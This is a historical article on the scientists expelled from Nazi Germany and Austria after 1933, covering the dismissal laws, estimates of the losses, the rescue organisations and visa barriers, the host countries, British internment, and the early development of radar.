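# Émigré scientists from Nazi Germany and the shift of capability to host powers

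## The dismissals of 1933 and what Germany lost

From 1933 the Nazi government drove a large share of Germany's leading physicists, chemists and mathematicians out of their posts, and most of them left the country. The regime persecuted the majority because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestors, and a minority for their politics. Many settled in Britain and the United States, where some later helped to build wartime technology, above all the atomic bomb. Historians and economists have studied the episode closely, partly for its own sake and partly to learn what makes the knowledge of persecuted experts useful in another country.

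In *Forced Migration and Scientific Change after 1933*, the historian Mitchell Ash puts more weight on what the receiving country offered émigré scientists (posts, money, collaborators) and on skills that people learn by working side by side than on the transfer of finished knowledge. The émigré chemist Michael Polanyi called such skills "tacit knowledge". Ash thinks the familiar account, in which Germany lost knowledge, the Allies gained it, and the bomb followed, is mistaken because it assumes that the émigrés would have done the same work at home and that they arrived with finished knowledge ready to use. Money and talent did not guarantee success. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics from Göttingen, took up the study of photosynthesis on moving to the United States, with generous funding from the Rockefeller Foundation, but his models grew more and more complex and never adequately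 described the process.

Klaus Fischer, a historian of science whom Ash discusses, raises a more radical objection. He points out that large-scale "big science" and molecular biology had both begun before 1933 and would probably have continued whether or not the Nazis came to power. Ash grants that political upheaval and scientific change have no necessary link, but replies that nobody can explain the timing or particular form of the changes without the forced migration. That reply may seem modest for molecular biology, but Fischer's objection has less force for a weapon that one side wants before the war ends, because timing is most of what matters.

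### The law of 7 April 1933

Just over two months after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the government enacted the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. German professors were civil servants, so the law applied to physics institutes as well as courts and town halls. The text is available in English from German History in Documents and Images (*Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, 1933). Section 3 retired civil servants "of non-Aryan descent". Section 4 allowed the authorities to dismiss anyone whose political past left doubt about their loyalty to the "national state". The highest Reich or state authority made the decision, and nobody could appeal. People with less than ten years' service got no pension, which must have hit younger scientists hardest.

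Four days later, on 11 April, the government defined "non-Aryan" to include anyone with even one Jewish parent or grandparent (*Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*, 1933, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library).

The law had exemptions, which were broad for older professors. Section 3 spared officials who had held their posts since 1 August 1914, those who had fought at the front in the First World War for Germany or its allies, and those whose father or son had died in it. Some who qualified left anyway. Franck, a veteran, could have stayed but resigned in protest that April. Counts of "dismissed" scientists usually include such people, which is reasonable, although they were not strictly dismissed.

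The exemptions lasted until 1935. That September, the Reich Citizenship Law confined citizenship to people of "German or kindred blood", and a regulation in November retired the remaining Jewish civil servants as of 31 December. *The Reich Citizenship Law* (1935), from German History in Documents and Images, includes both texts. Front-line veterans also lost their posts but kept a full pension. The November regulation defined a Jew more narrowly than the 1933 rule had, as someone with three Jewish grandparents, or with two and a further tie, such as membership of a Jewish congregation or a Jewish spouse.

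In March 1938 Germany annexed Austria, and officials there did within months what had taken years in Germany. According to the University of Vienna's *Expulsion of teachers and students in 1938*, the university's professors swore an oath to Hitler on 22 March, and the authorities shut out those whom they classed as Jews or knew as political opponents. A decree in May was the Austrian counterpart of the 1933 law. The purge affected around 350 teachers, more than 200 of them on "racial" grounds and 130 on political ones. They included the mathematician Kurt Gödel and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, a Nobel laureate who had left Berlin for Britain in 1933 and later accepted a post in Austria. *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (Physics Today, 2018) calls his decision to accept that post ill-fated.

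### How much of German science left

Estimates of the total loss differ widely. Grüttner and Kinas, in *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* (2007), found figures in the literature ranging from about 15% to 39% of academics. The highest figure goes back to a 1956 study by Christian von Ferber, who compared the teaching staff of 1931 with that of 1938 and counted the whole difference as a loss through emigration. That difference also included people who had died or changed jobs in the normal way, as well as dismissed scholars who never emigrated. The figure is therefore wrong, but writers repeated it for decades.

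A much earlier count, by the American sociologist Edward Hartshorne, has held up better. He calculated in 1937 that German universities had dismissed 16.3% of their teachers by April 1936. Kinas checked this against the archives of four universities and found 385 dismissals where Hartshorne had 386, although Hartshorne's errors at two of the four cancelled out. The purge was not over in 1936, so the 16.3% is a minimum, and a year later Hartshorne raised it to about 21%.

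The economist Waldinger (2012) gives the most detailed figures for physics, chemistry and mathematics in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. He took the staff of 35 German and Austrian universities from a directory of scholars, matched the names against lists of the dismissed compiled by relief workers and historians, and looked up everyone's publications in leading journals. The table covers dismissals between 1933 and 1940. The shares of papers and citations refer to work published between 1928 and 1932.

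| Subject | Number dismissed | Share of scientists | Share of top-journal papers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 51 | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 69 | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 43 | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The regime dismissed 15.0% of physicists, who had written 23.8% of the physics papers in top journals and received 64% of the citations. On average, a dismissed physicist had published less than twice as many of these papers as a colleague who stayed, but had received about ten times as many citations. Dismissed mathematicians averaged about seven times as many citations as those who stayed, and dismissed chemists not quite twice as many. Eleven of the dismissed had won a Nobel Prize or later won one. Waldinger estimates that the damage to the departments they left lasted until at least 1980.

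Other counts are higher. The Nuclear Museum says that 25% of German physicists lost their jobs. The historian Ute Deichmann, in an interview with the student newspaper Minnesota Daily, put the share of chemists who emigrated or lost their posts at 25%, and the share of physicists who emigrated at between 16% and 25%. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in who is counted. Waldinger includes only people with the right to lecture at a university, which leaves out assistants and the staff of separate research institutes. He also omits Breslau and Königsberg because those cities were no longer German after 1945. Physics Today traced 129 physicists from a 1936 list of displaced scholars that relief workers had drawn up to help them find jobs. The list includes Otto Frisch and Edward Teller, who later worked on the atomic bomb but were still junior in 1933, so a count of established lecturers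 could easily miss them.

The losses also fell very unevenly. Göttingen lost 8 of its 20 physicists and 10 of its 16 mathematicians. Heidelberg lost three of its five mathematicians and not a single physicist. Ash cites a separate count of 50 émigré physicists, all of whom came from just fifteen institutions. These were generally the larger and more innovative ones, and they employed 65% of the country's university physicists, while the other twenty-one institutions had no émigrés at all. If skills really do pass between people at the same bench, then losing most of a working group costs more than losing the same number of people from all over the country. (The departmental figures need some care. Waldinger's table has no dismissed physicist at Tübingen, yet Hans Bethe was teaching there when, according to the Nuclear Museum, a student broke the news that Bethe no longer had a job.)

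### What the citation shares say about weapons

The 64% does not measure how much of Germany's potential to build an atomic bomb left the country.

A few scientists account for much of the measured loss. Waldinger's most-cited physicist is Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian at the Technical University of Berlin, with a yearly average of about 620 on a measure that weights papers by their citations. Peter Paul Ewald, Max Born, Schrödinger and Albert Einstein together total about 518. John von Neumann leads the mathematicians by a factor of two. Waldinger counts both Wigner and von Neumann as dismissed in 1933, but Princeton University had hired them in 1930, so Germany had partly lost them before Hitler took office. Without these two, the physics and mathematics shares would presumably be a good deal lower.

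Another problem is that Waldinger counted citations up to the present day, so the shares reflect what scientists found useful over the next eighty years, which no official in 1933 could have known. The papers also date from 1928 to 1932, years before the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Citations to a physicist's work from around 1930 are decent evidence of ability and of some standing among colleagues, but they cannot show who would be good at a problem that did not yet exist.

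Academic papers record little of the engineering and project management that a weapons programme needs in large amounts. Judged by citations, chemistry appears the least damaged of the three subjects, but making a bomb takes a great deal of chemistry and chemical engineering. The shares also don't measure what Germany kept. About 85% of the physicists stayed in their posts, including Werner Heisenberg, who won the Nobel Prize for 1932, and Germany still had able physicists in 1939. The figures support the narrower conclusion that the regime pushed out an unusually influential group of scientists, with far greater losses in physics and mathematics than in chemistry.

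### Who counts as an émigré

An émigré scientist is a scientist or engineer who left Germany, or a country under its rule or influence, because of persecution or the threat of it. The term clearly includes Max Born, a German professor whom the 1933 law removed from Göttingen, and the Austrians who lost their posts in 1938.

Several of the most important people in the history of the bomb were neither German nor Austrian. Leo Szilard, Wigner and Teller were Hungarians who had built careers in Germany that were cut short in 1933. Enrico Fermi never held a permanent German post, and he left Italy in 1938 after Mussolini's government passed racial laws that threatened his wife, who was Jewish. Germany did not expel Fermi, but Italy was its ally and was following a similar policy, so he still fits the definition.

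Princeton recruited John von Neumann through an ordinary academic offer in 1930, and the California Institute of Technology hired Theodore von Kármán in the same way that year. The Nazi takeover ended any prospect of a career back in Germany, but it did not prompt their moves. Lists of "Hitler's gifts" to America tend to include both men anyway, which overstates the effect of persecution and understates how well American universities could already recruit with good salaries and secure posts.

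### Knowing how and being able to produce

Four pieces of wartime technology come up again and again in this history.

A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echo from an aircraft or a ship. The delay gives the distance, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from about 150 kilometres away. Shorter waves allow a narrower beam from a smaller aerial, but in the 1930s engineers found it hard to generate them with enough power.

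A cipher machine replaces each letter of a message with another and changes the replacement rule at every keystroke. The German Enigma did this with rotating wired wheels. Anyone with the same machine and starting settings can reverse the process, while an eavesdropper has to work out which of an enormous number of settings the sender used.

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, when a neutron strikes it. The split releases a great deal of energy and typically two or three neutrons. If enough of these neutrons split other nuclei, a chain reaction occurs.

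Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in mass. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical. Isotope separation sorts the two by their slight difference in mass, for instance by pushing a uranium gas through fine porous barriers thousands of times.

Capability here means being able to produce a working technology at useful scale, which takes more than knowing how. A physicist can work out on a few sheets of paper that porous barriers will enrich uranium, and a refugee could take that calculation to a new country. Refugees could not bring what was needed to produce kilograms of uranium-235, which takes a vast plant, the electricity to run it, firms that can manufacture the barriers, and an organisation that can keep thousands of people at the task for years.

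A host power is a state that takes in exiled experts and can put money, industry and organisation behind their work. Many countries took in exiles but could not support them in this way. Turkey, for example, recruited émigrés because it lacked a research system and wanted their help in building one. What refugees and hosts each contributed has to be settled case by case, because it does not divide neatly into ideas from the refugees and everything else from the hosts. Ash doubts even the milder claim that the émigrés brought theory while the British and Americans brought apparatus and experimental skill, because émigrés took part in every side of the bomb project.

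A ruler or regime might use artificial intelligence (AI) to make its hold on power very hard to undo, which is known as AI-enabled entrenchment. The experience of the 1930s refugees suggests that such a regime might still fail if it drove out experts who then strengthened its rivals. But those refugees could go to states whose industry could match or outdo Germany's. Exiled AI researchers would need a host with enough compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. There might not be one.

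## Where the refugees found work, 1933 to 1939

A dismissed scientist who wanted to continue working in another country needed a contact there, a short grant to live on, a visa, and eventually a permanent post. The order varied, and few people got all four quickly. Many spent years on temporary funding in other people's laboratories, often in more than one country, before any government took an interest in what they knew.

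Germany did not formally stop Jews from emigrating in the 1930s, but it impoverished those who left. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024), a study of what became of the dismissed Jewish academics, explains that the authorities used the "Reich Flight Tax" to confiscate the property of Jews who had left or seemed about to leave. Even a small grant could therefore determine whether someone stayed in science.

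### Otto Frisch's route to Birmingham

Otto Frisch is a good example because in 1933 he was able but still junior. He came from a Jewish family in Vienna, and in 1930 he became an assistant to the physicist Otto Stern in Hamburg. Stern's group sent thin beams of atoms or molecules through a vacuum and measured how magnetic fields or crystal surfaces deflected them. The apparatus was delicate. In an earlier experiment of this kind, which Stern had planned with Walther Gerlach in Frankfurt, the parts had to stay aligned to within about a hundredth of a millimetre for hours, and the glass pumps often broke, according to *Otto Stern (1888-1969)* (2011). Frisch later described his Hamburg job as that of a "high-class technician", according to the biographical article *Otto Robert Frisch*. He was learning the kind of bench skill that Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

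The University of Hamburg dismissed Otto Frisch as a "non-Aryan" on 31 July 1933, according to its records. Otto Stern found him a year's work in Patrick Blackett's laboratory at Birkbeck College, London, where he studied artificial radioactivity. Niels Bohr invited him to Copenhagen during that year, according to Trinity College, Cambridge, which holds his papers. Stern left for Pittsburgh with his long-standing collaborator Immanuel Estermann, so the Hamburg group lost its core members.

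Frisch stayed with Bohr for five years, but he was not secure there. The *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Otto Robert Frisch* (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1982) describes how he lost his nationality when Germany annexed Austria in 1938. His father was briefly held in the Dachau concentration camp and then had to look for work in Sweden, and Frisch sent small sums to relatives from his modest pay.

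In 1939 Frisch moved again, to the University of Birmingham, as an assistant to the physicist Mark Oliphant. Rudolf Peierls, a theoretical physicist from Berlin, was already a professor there. Peierls had been studying in England when Hitler came to power and stayed, and British physicists helped him get the Birmingham chair in 1937, according to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. Frisch was 34 when he left Copenhagen and had worked in three countries in six years. He did not settle permanently until Cambridge gave him a chair in 1947.

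### The rescue organisations

A well-connected professor found Frisch a place. Many others depended on a few organisations that academics and foundations had set up in a hurry.

The first British organisation to help the dismissed academics was the Academic Assistance Council. William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics (LSE), was in Vienna in the spring of 1933 when he learned of the dismissals. Leo Szilard, who had just left Berlin, met him there and urged him to organise help. Accounts differ on who started what, and Michael Cox of the LSE points out that Beveridge's own version leaves Szilard out. The Council, whose president was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, published its first appeal on 22 May with 41 signatures. By August it had raised nearly £10,000, most of it from British academics, according to *Our History* by Cara, as the Council is now called.

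Each applicant filled in a questionnaire about age, field, religion, former income, languages, family and preferred country, and the Council acted as a clearing house between applicants and universities. It paid their living costs while they looked for something better, and took up their cases with the Home Office, which controlled entry to Britain. According to the historian Paul Weindling in *Safe Haven*, refugee biologists often began by taking a second doctorate, which proved that they were competent and got them used to British ways. It also gave them a supervisor who could write references.

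A June 1934 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past gives the Council's figures for roughly its first year. The Council knew of 1,202 displaced academics and had given maintenance grants to 49. London institutions had taken 67 people, Cambridge 31, Oxford 17 and Manchester 16. The United States had taken 58, Turkey 33, the Netherlands 26 and France 11. These add up to about 260, so more than a year after the law, most of the displaced academics had no place in any of the main destinations. Some were still in Germany.

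In 1936 the Council accepted that the emergency would last and became the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning. It also absorbed the staff and files of an association in Zurich that the exiled pathologist Philipp Schwartz had founded to find posts for his colleagues.

According to Cox, the Council and the Society had helped at least 900 scholars by the outbreak of war. Cara's history gives a figure of about 2,000 people, and elsewhere Cara gives a range of 1,500 to 2,000. The higher figures seem to cover a longer period, and "help" could mean anything from a year's money to a letter of introduction. The lower figure is safer for the 1930s. Between 1933 and 1939 the organisation raised about £100,000, or some £4 million at today's prices. Even if all of that had gone to 900 people, each would have received little more than £100, so the grants could only support people until somebody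 else employed them.

The Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars did similar work in the United States, mostly by giving universities money to employ a refugee. It began with scholars from Germany and in 1938 widened its scope to every country that the Nazis overran, according to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*. About 6,000 people asked it for help over its twelve years, and 335 of them, fewer than 6%, received grants. The 6,000 included members of other professions as well as scholars, and the Committee referred many people to other organisations, so the low rate doesn't mean that everyone else stayed trapped in Europe.

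The Rockefeller Foundation, a large American philanthropy that had paid for much European research in the 1920s, opened a fund for dismissed scholars in 1933. It typically paid half a scholar's salary if a university or research institute would employ them. The Rockefeller Archive Center counts 303 scholars who received aid between 1933 and 1945, including Szilard. Six had already won a Nobel Prize and six more won one later. The total includes 89 people in a separate emergency programme that began in 1940, of whom only 52 reached America and took up posts.

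Adding the three organisations' totals would give too high a number, because the organisations passed cases to one another and a scholar could easily appear on more than one list.

All three had to choose, and the Rockefeller Foundation was the most open about how it chose. When its officers debated the 1940 programme, its vice-president Thomas Appleget warned of confusion between "the hardboiled desire to save intellect and the humanitarian desire to save lives". The programme took people who were outstanding in their field, still in their productive years and likely to improve American scholarship. These criteria were harsh on everyone else, and they meant that the people American universities received had been selected twice, first by German universities that hired them on merit and then by foundation officers looking for the best.

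### Visas, scarce jobs and prejudice

American law limited the number of immigrants from each country. A scholar could get a visa outside the quota, but by 1940 this required the promise of a teaching post for at least two years, so a one-year place like the one that brought Frisch to London would not have been enough. Universities were reluctant to promise two years' salary to someone they had never met, and the refugee could not easily come over to meet them. The Foundation's half-salaries presumably helped most in overcoming this reluctance.

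Many British officials wanted fewer refugees. Cox cites the historian Louise London, who argues that the government could have done much more but held back because it feared the cost, shared some of the prejudice against them, and did not want trouble over Jewish emigration to Palestine. British policy became more generous after the pogrom of November 1938. By then far more people were trying to leave, and at an international conference at Evian that summer almost every country had declined to take in more refugees.

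The Depression made it harder for refugees to find work, since native-born graduates were also unemployed. British doctors kept most refugee doctors from practising until the war. Weindling reports that an association of British chemists demanded that scientific jobs go only to British nationals. University physicists do not seem to have organised against refugees, and some of the most eminent worked for the Council, so a physicist probably had an easier time in Britain than a doctor.

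Antisemitism was a barrier in the host countries too. The Council's appeal stressed that many victims had no Jewish connection, partly because its founders worried that a campaign for Jews would stir up hostility in Britain. Esther Simpson, the officer who did much of its daily work, came from a Jewish family in Leeds and changed her surname from Sinovitch in 1933. In the United States, many universities limited the number of Jews they admitted or hired, and large chemical firms seldom employed Jewish chemists. The Emergency Committee's files, held by the New York Public Library, contain American academics' opinions of each applicant's personality and teaching. Such judgements left plenty of room for prejudice, although the list of 335 grants does not show how often it decided a case.

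The barrier to jobs in industry affected the transfer of capability to host countries. A refugee chemist at a university could teach and publish, but the knowledge of how to run a chemical process at industrial scale was inside the firms.

### What a colleague abroad was worth

The mathematician Richard Courant lost his position at Göttingen in 1933, spent a year in Cambridge and then moved to New York University. Dozens of former colleagues wrote to him for help. He found the young mathematician Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge, later helped him get a permanent one at the University of Kentucky, and eventually brought him to New York.

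Stories like this suggest that contacts helped scholars get out, but they cannot show how much, because well-connected scholars were often also better known and might have got out anyway. Becker and colleagues tried to measure how much contacts helped. They listed 1,370 dismissed academics from every subject who had at least one Jewish grandparent, and traced where 1,327 of them were at several dates between 1929 and 1945. Their sources included the relief workers' 1936 list of displaced scholars, dozens of histories of single universities and subjects, shipping lists, naturalisation records and obituaries.

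By January 1939, 74% of these academics had emigrated, compared with 31% of the Jewish population as a whole. By January 1945, the figures were 81% and 51%. The Nazis had murdered about 6% of the academics or driven them to their deaths.

For each person, the researchers counted "early émigré" colleagues, meaning Jewish academics who had worked in the same subject and city at some point between 1929 and 1933 and had left Germany by the start of 1935. The average was about eleven. They then compared people from the same subject and city who had slightly different numbers of these colleagues because of ordinary job moves. For example, Stefan Cohn-Vossen left Göttingen for Cologne in 1930 and later emigrated early, so a mathematician who had joined Göttingen before he left had one more useful contact than one who came just afterwards.

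However, someone with many such colleagues might have been unusually restless or sought after, and so more likely to leave in any case. To separate this from the effect of the contacts themselves, the researchers used the exemptions in the 1933 law. A colleague who had fought at the front could usually keep his post until 1935, while one who had served behind the lines lost his at once, and this difference had little to do with the person whose emigration the researchers wanted to explain. They first estimated how far early dismissals led to early departures, and found that each additional colleague dismissed in 1933 or 1934 led to about 0.65 more early émigrés. They then used only this part of the variation in contacts to predict who emigrated, a method economists call instrumental variables.

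In the working-paper version, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2023) estimate that ten more early émigrés among an academic's former colleagues raised the chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5.0 percentage points, or 5.3 points without the instrumental variable. The effect is about as large as that of having worked abroad before 1933. As a check, they reassigned academics to random subjects a thousand times, and none of the results was as large as the actual estimate.

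The method works only if a colleague's dismissal affected other people by sending that colleague abroad, not by frightening them into leaving. Becker and colleagues reply that the law was public and newspapers listed the dismissed, so everyone had the same warning. This isn't quite convincing, because seeing half of one's own colleagues dismissed is surely more alarming than reading about it. But they also found that people who had more colleagues dismissed early were no more likely to leave early themselves, which is evidence against fear as the main cause.

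Ten more contacts among early émigrés raised the chance of getting out by 3.5 percentage points in the natural sciences and medicine, compared with 14.8 points in the humanities and social sciences. Contacts probably mattered less for scientists because their foreign colleagues were used to reading papers in German and could judge a German scientist from published work, whereas outsiders found it much harder to assess a legal historian. On these figures, most of the physicists and chemists who got out would have done so without the help of early émigrés.

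The effect on where people went looks far bigger. Ten more early émigré contacts in Britain or the United States raised an academic's chance of going to one of those two countries by 43 percentage points, and ten more in other countries lowered it by 36. (Ten is a lot, since the average academic had between five and six contacts of each kind.) These estimates deserve less trust than the first one, because dismissal dates cannot predict which country a colleague chose and so could not be used as an instrument. They also combine all subjects. If they are roughly right, though, a country that let in a few dozen scholars in 1933 could expect their colleagues to follow, and a country that turned them away also lost colleagues who would have come later.

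Two academics who had been colleagues in Germany had a 5% chance of working in the same subject and city between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3% for two who had not been colleagues. Old ties therefore helped a great deal in relative terms, but German research groups usually broke up, and most of the skill that belonged to a group rather than to its individual members was lost.

### What the hosts could do with them

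Of the academics in the study, 473 were in the United States by January 1945 and 246 in Britain. Palestine had 67, Switzerland 46, Turkey 36 and the Soviet Union 6. Britain's share had been larger earlier because many academics, including Courant and Szilard, went there first and then moved to America.

Britain and the United States had strong universities and a great deal of industry, but in the 1930s neither government set out to use the refugees. Private bodies selected them and universities employed them, generally to continue the research they were known for. Joseph Willits of the Rockefeller Foundation, who wanted to benefit American universities, wrote in 1940 that he would "shop for the best". Weapons do not seem to have been a consideration. By 1939 both countries had a number of first-rate physicists in ordinary academic jobs, and the factories and money to support their work if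 a need arose.

Turkey was keener, and its new universities had posts to fill while British departments were taking people one by one. By June 1934 it had taken three times as many displaced academics as France. Istanbul employed 51 of the academics in the study at some point between 1934 and 1945, more than any other university except Cambridge, which employed 57. Reputation also mattered less there. The physicist Wolfgang Gleissberg, who was not well known when Breslau dismissed him, found a post in Istanbul. Only 36 of the academics were in all of Turkey in January 1945, so many must have moved on. Turkey could make excellent use of émigrés as teachers, but it had very little industry to support a large technical project.

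In the Soviet Union, some refugees found work at the Ukrainian Physico-Technical Institute in Kharkov, which opened in 1928. The physicist Mikhail Shifman (2015) describes its recruitment of foreigners in his *Introduction* to a book about physicists under totalitarian rule. The institute's first director had the idea of inviting German and Austrian physicists who were in danger at home as Jews or communists. Foreigners received part of their pay in hard currency and could use shops that were closed to Soviet citizens, while several million people starved in Ukraine. Fritz Houtermans and Fritz Lange, both German communists, fled there from the Nazis in 1935. Others came for different reasons. Alexander Weissberg, an Austrian engineer, arrived in 1931 as a convinced communist, and the Hungarian László Tisza came in 1935 after his own government had jailed him as a communist sympathiser.

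Judged by its staff and projects, this was a better place than Birkbeck for turning knowledge into capability. The ministry for heavy industry had commissioned Weissberg to build a low-temperature research station for the nitrogen industry. Lev Landau, later a Nobel laureate, ran the theory group, and another group worked in secret on radar.

Stalin's Great Purge wrecked the institute in 1937 and 1938. The secret police arrested Weissberg and then Houtermans, and tortured Houtermans until he confessed to being a German spy. In 1940, after Stalin's pact with Hitler, they handed both men over to the Gestapo. The Soviet secret police also shot Konrad Weisselberg, another of the foreigners, and several of the institute's best Soviet physicists. Landau spent a year in prison. Martin and Barbara Ruhemann, who worked on low temperatures, waited six months for exit visas and then reached England.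 Tisza got away to Paris and later became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The police now treated foreign contacts, which had been useful to refugees elsewhere, as evidence of treason. They held Alexander Leipunsky, who as director had brought in many of the foreigners, for eight weeks and extracted a confession that he had brought "the spy Houtermans" into the country and overrated the importance of links with Western science.

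The police left Lange alone, for reasons Shifman does not know. In 1940 he and two Soviet colleagues, Vladimir Shpinel and Victor Maslov, sent the government a proposal for a fission bomb and a method of separating isotopes to obtain the uranium-235. The government did not act on it at the time.

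## Radar and codebreaking: work from which refugees were mostly excluded

When Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, the German and Austrian refugees living there became enemy aliens, the legal status of any citizen of an enemy state living in an Allied country, including those whom that state had driven out. For about the next two years, this status largely determined what refugee scientists in Britain could work on, and it kept nearly all of them out of radar and codebreaking, the secret work Britain most needed in 1940. The common claim that émigrés from Germany were central to both is mostly wrong.

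### Tribunals and internment

In the last months of 1939 the Home Office set up 120 tribunals to examine the country's Germans and Austrians, according to Aberystwyth University's *Internment*. The police interned anyone the tribunals placed in category A as a security risk. People in category B stayed free, but they needed police approval to travel more than five miles and could not own a camera, a map, binoculars or a car, according to the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft's *Austrians in the British Army*. Those in category C faced only the peacetime restrictions on foreigners.

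Hansard's *Written Answers* (1940), part of Parliament's official record, gives the totals as of 1 March 1940. The tribunals had dealt with 73,353 people. They had interned 569, fewer than 1%, restricted another 6,782, and left 64,244 free. The answer does not account for the remaining 1,750 or so. At least 55,457 of the total, or three-quarters, were refugees from the Nazis. A refugee physicist with a university post could expect to be in category C, the group left free.

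Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and the system broke down within days. On 11 May the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered the internment of all German and Austrian men in a zone along the east and south-east coasts, whatever their category. According to Hansard, he told the Commons on 20 June that chief constables elsewhere could arrest anyone in category C whom they doubted, and that a general review of cases was out of the question. In the same exchange, one MP asked whether it would not be better to intern all foreigners.

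By early July the camps held about 27,000 Germans and Austrians. The government shipped more than 7,500 people to Canada and Australia, and on 2 July a German submarine sank one of the ships, the *Arandora Star*, killing over 700. The disaster turned public opinion against internment.

Some MPs had already complained about the waste of talent, according to Hansard. On 27 June, one asked Anderson whether he knew that interning aliens with technical knowledge was hurting the war effort. Anderson did know, and promised to consider individual cases. A week later, another MP suggested putting the scientists together in a supervised "colony" to pool their knowledge. Anderson thought this unworkable, but said he was already exempting or releasing any scientist who was friendly to Britain and able to help.

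The releases took some time. A committee of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, advised the Home Office on which internees were distinguished or useful. The physiologist A. V. Hill led the effort, and Esther Simpson, who had run much of the rescue work of the 1930s, pressed for releases case by case. Doctors had a separate committee, and by October they could be released within ten days, according to Weindling's *The Royal Society of Medicine Committee for the Release of Aliens*. But that same month an MP asked Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, whether his department applied for the release of engineers and scientists it needed. He answered "No, Sir", according to Hansard, because security was the Home Office's responsibility.

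Herbert Morrison, Anderson's successor, announced on 26 November that the two departments would search the camps for men with scarce skills, as New Zealand's Evening Post reported in *Alien Scientists* (1940). Policy was still inconsistent two months later. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Interned Refugees to Work in Pioneer Corps Only* (1941) reports that Morrison barred internees from a new training scheme for munitions workers unless they were unfit for the Pioneer Corps, the army's labour units.

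According to Hansard, the authorities had released about 5,200 people by mid-October and still held 14,400 in Britain, including Italians. By 1942 only about 5,000 remained in the camps. The National Archives' *Home Office*, a guide to the internees' files, notes that the government later recognised that it had acted too hastily.

### Closed laboratories

Most interned scientists were held for less than a year. The restrictions on secret work lasted longer and also affected people the police never arrested.

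Rudolf Peierls, the Berlin-born professor of theoretical physics at Birmingham, for example, was in the most lenient category, and the Home Office approved his naturalisation in February 1940. This allowed him to take part in civil defence, but officials did not immediately trust him with secrets. According to *1940–45*, a chapter on his war years, the limits on his research continued to cause trouble throughout the first year of the war.

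Birmingham's physics department was developing radar for the Admiralty under Mark Oliphant, who had brought Otto Frisch there in 1939. Roff notes in *Making the Jitterbug Work* (2019) that neither Frisch nor Rudolf Peierls had clearance for this work. They had time to think about uranium, which most officials considered a remote prospect, and in March 1940 they wrote the memorandum that put a practical atomic bomb on the British government's agenda. Peierls later recalled that even then, officials briefly ruled that he could not continue with the project because he was an alien (Digital Commonwealth, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Rudolf Peierls, 1986*, 1986).

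Industry had similar rules. Dennis Gabor, a Hungarian engineer who had left Berlin in 1933 and later won a Nobel Prize for inventing holography, worked for an electrical firm in Rugby, which gave him a hut outside its security fence.

The location of the laboratories was a further obstacle. The government's main radar laboratory was at Swanage on the south coast from May 1940, and the Admiralty's was near Portsmouth. Much of the south and east had just become a protected area closed to enemy aliens, so even a German physicist who obtained clearance would have had trouble living near the work.

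Some parts of the British government were more suspicious of foreigners than others. Photiadou (2021), in *The Detention of Non-Enemy Civilians Escaping to Britain during the Second World War*, studied a London camp where the Security Service, MI5, held new arrivals from Allied and neutral countries. About 34,000 people passed through it between 1941 and 1945. MI5 kept fewer than 300 of them in further detention and confirmed fifty as enemy agents. Photiadou finds that MI5 remained wary of foreigners throughout the war, while the Home Office and the War Office often saw the same people as victims or allies. MI5 was probably at least as wary of German refugees, who, unlike the people held at the camp, were enemy aliens.

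Nicholas Kurti, a Hungarian physicist who had left Breslau for Oxford in 1933, seems to have claimed that refugees whose loyalty was beyond doubt worked on radar, while less trusted ones were assigned to the atomic bomb because nobody expected it to succeed. This version appears in TheArticle's *Tales from a wartime internment camp*, which draws on his anecdotes. According to the article, Kurti liked to embellish. Its account of the bomb agrees with others, but the part about radar cannot be right for 1939 and 1940, when Britain kept even Peierls out of radar work. It fits better from about 1941, when some refugees did start to work on radar, several of them straight from the internment camps.

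### The magnetron and the Tizard mission

By then British physicists had solved radar's hardest problem, which was to generate short waves with enough power. The width of an aerial's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish one metre across gives a beam of about six degrees. Britain's early airborne sets used a wavelength of 1.5 metres, which would have required an aerial 15 metres across for the same beam, not far short of the wingspan of a Blenheim bomber. But the best American device for generating 10-centimetre waves, the klystron, produced only about one watt.

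John Randall and Harry Boot, two British physicists in Oliphant's department, got the first cavity magnetron to work on 21 February 1940, according to the American radio observatory NRAO. The magnetron is a copper block with a hole through the middle and a ring of smaller cavities around it, each opening into the hole through a slot. A heated rod in the centre, the cathode, gives off electrons. A voltage pulls them outwards and a magnet bends their paths, so they sweep past the slots and set up electrical oscillations in the cavities, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes a note. The size of the cavities fixes the wavelength.

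The prototype magnetron was a laboratory device that needed vacuum pumps and a heavy electromagnet. Britain's General Electric Company (GEC), which was unrelated to the American company of that name, turned it into a sealed valve with a permanent magnet weighing about six pounds. According to a University of Edinburgh presentation (2024), GEC's version initially produced 3 kilowatts, a better cathode raised that to 15, and by 1941 the output was over 100. In September 1940 a radar set on land at Swanage detected a surfaced submarine 11 kilometres away. Flight trials in a Blenheim began in March 1941, and the navy put its first magnetron radar on corvettes, the small ships that escorted convoys.

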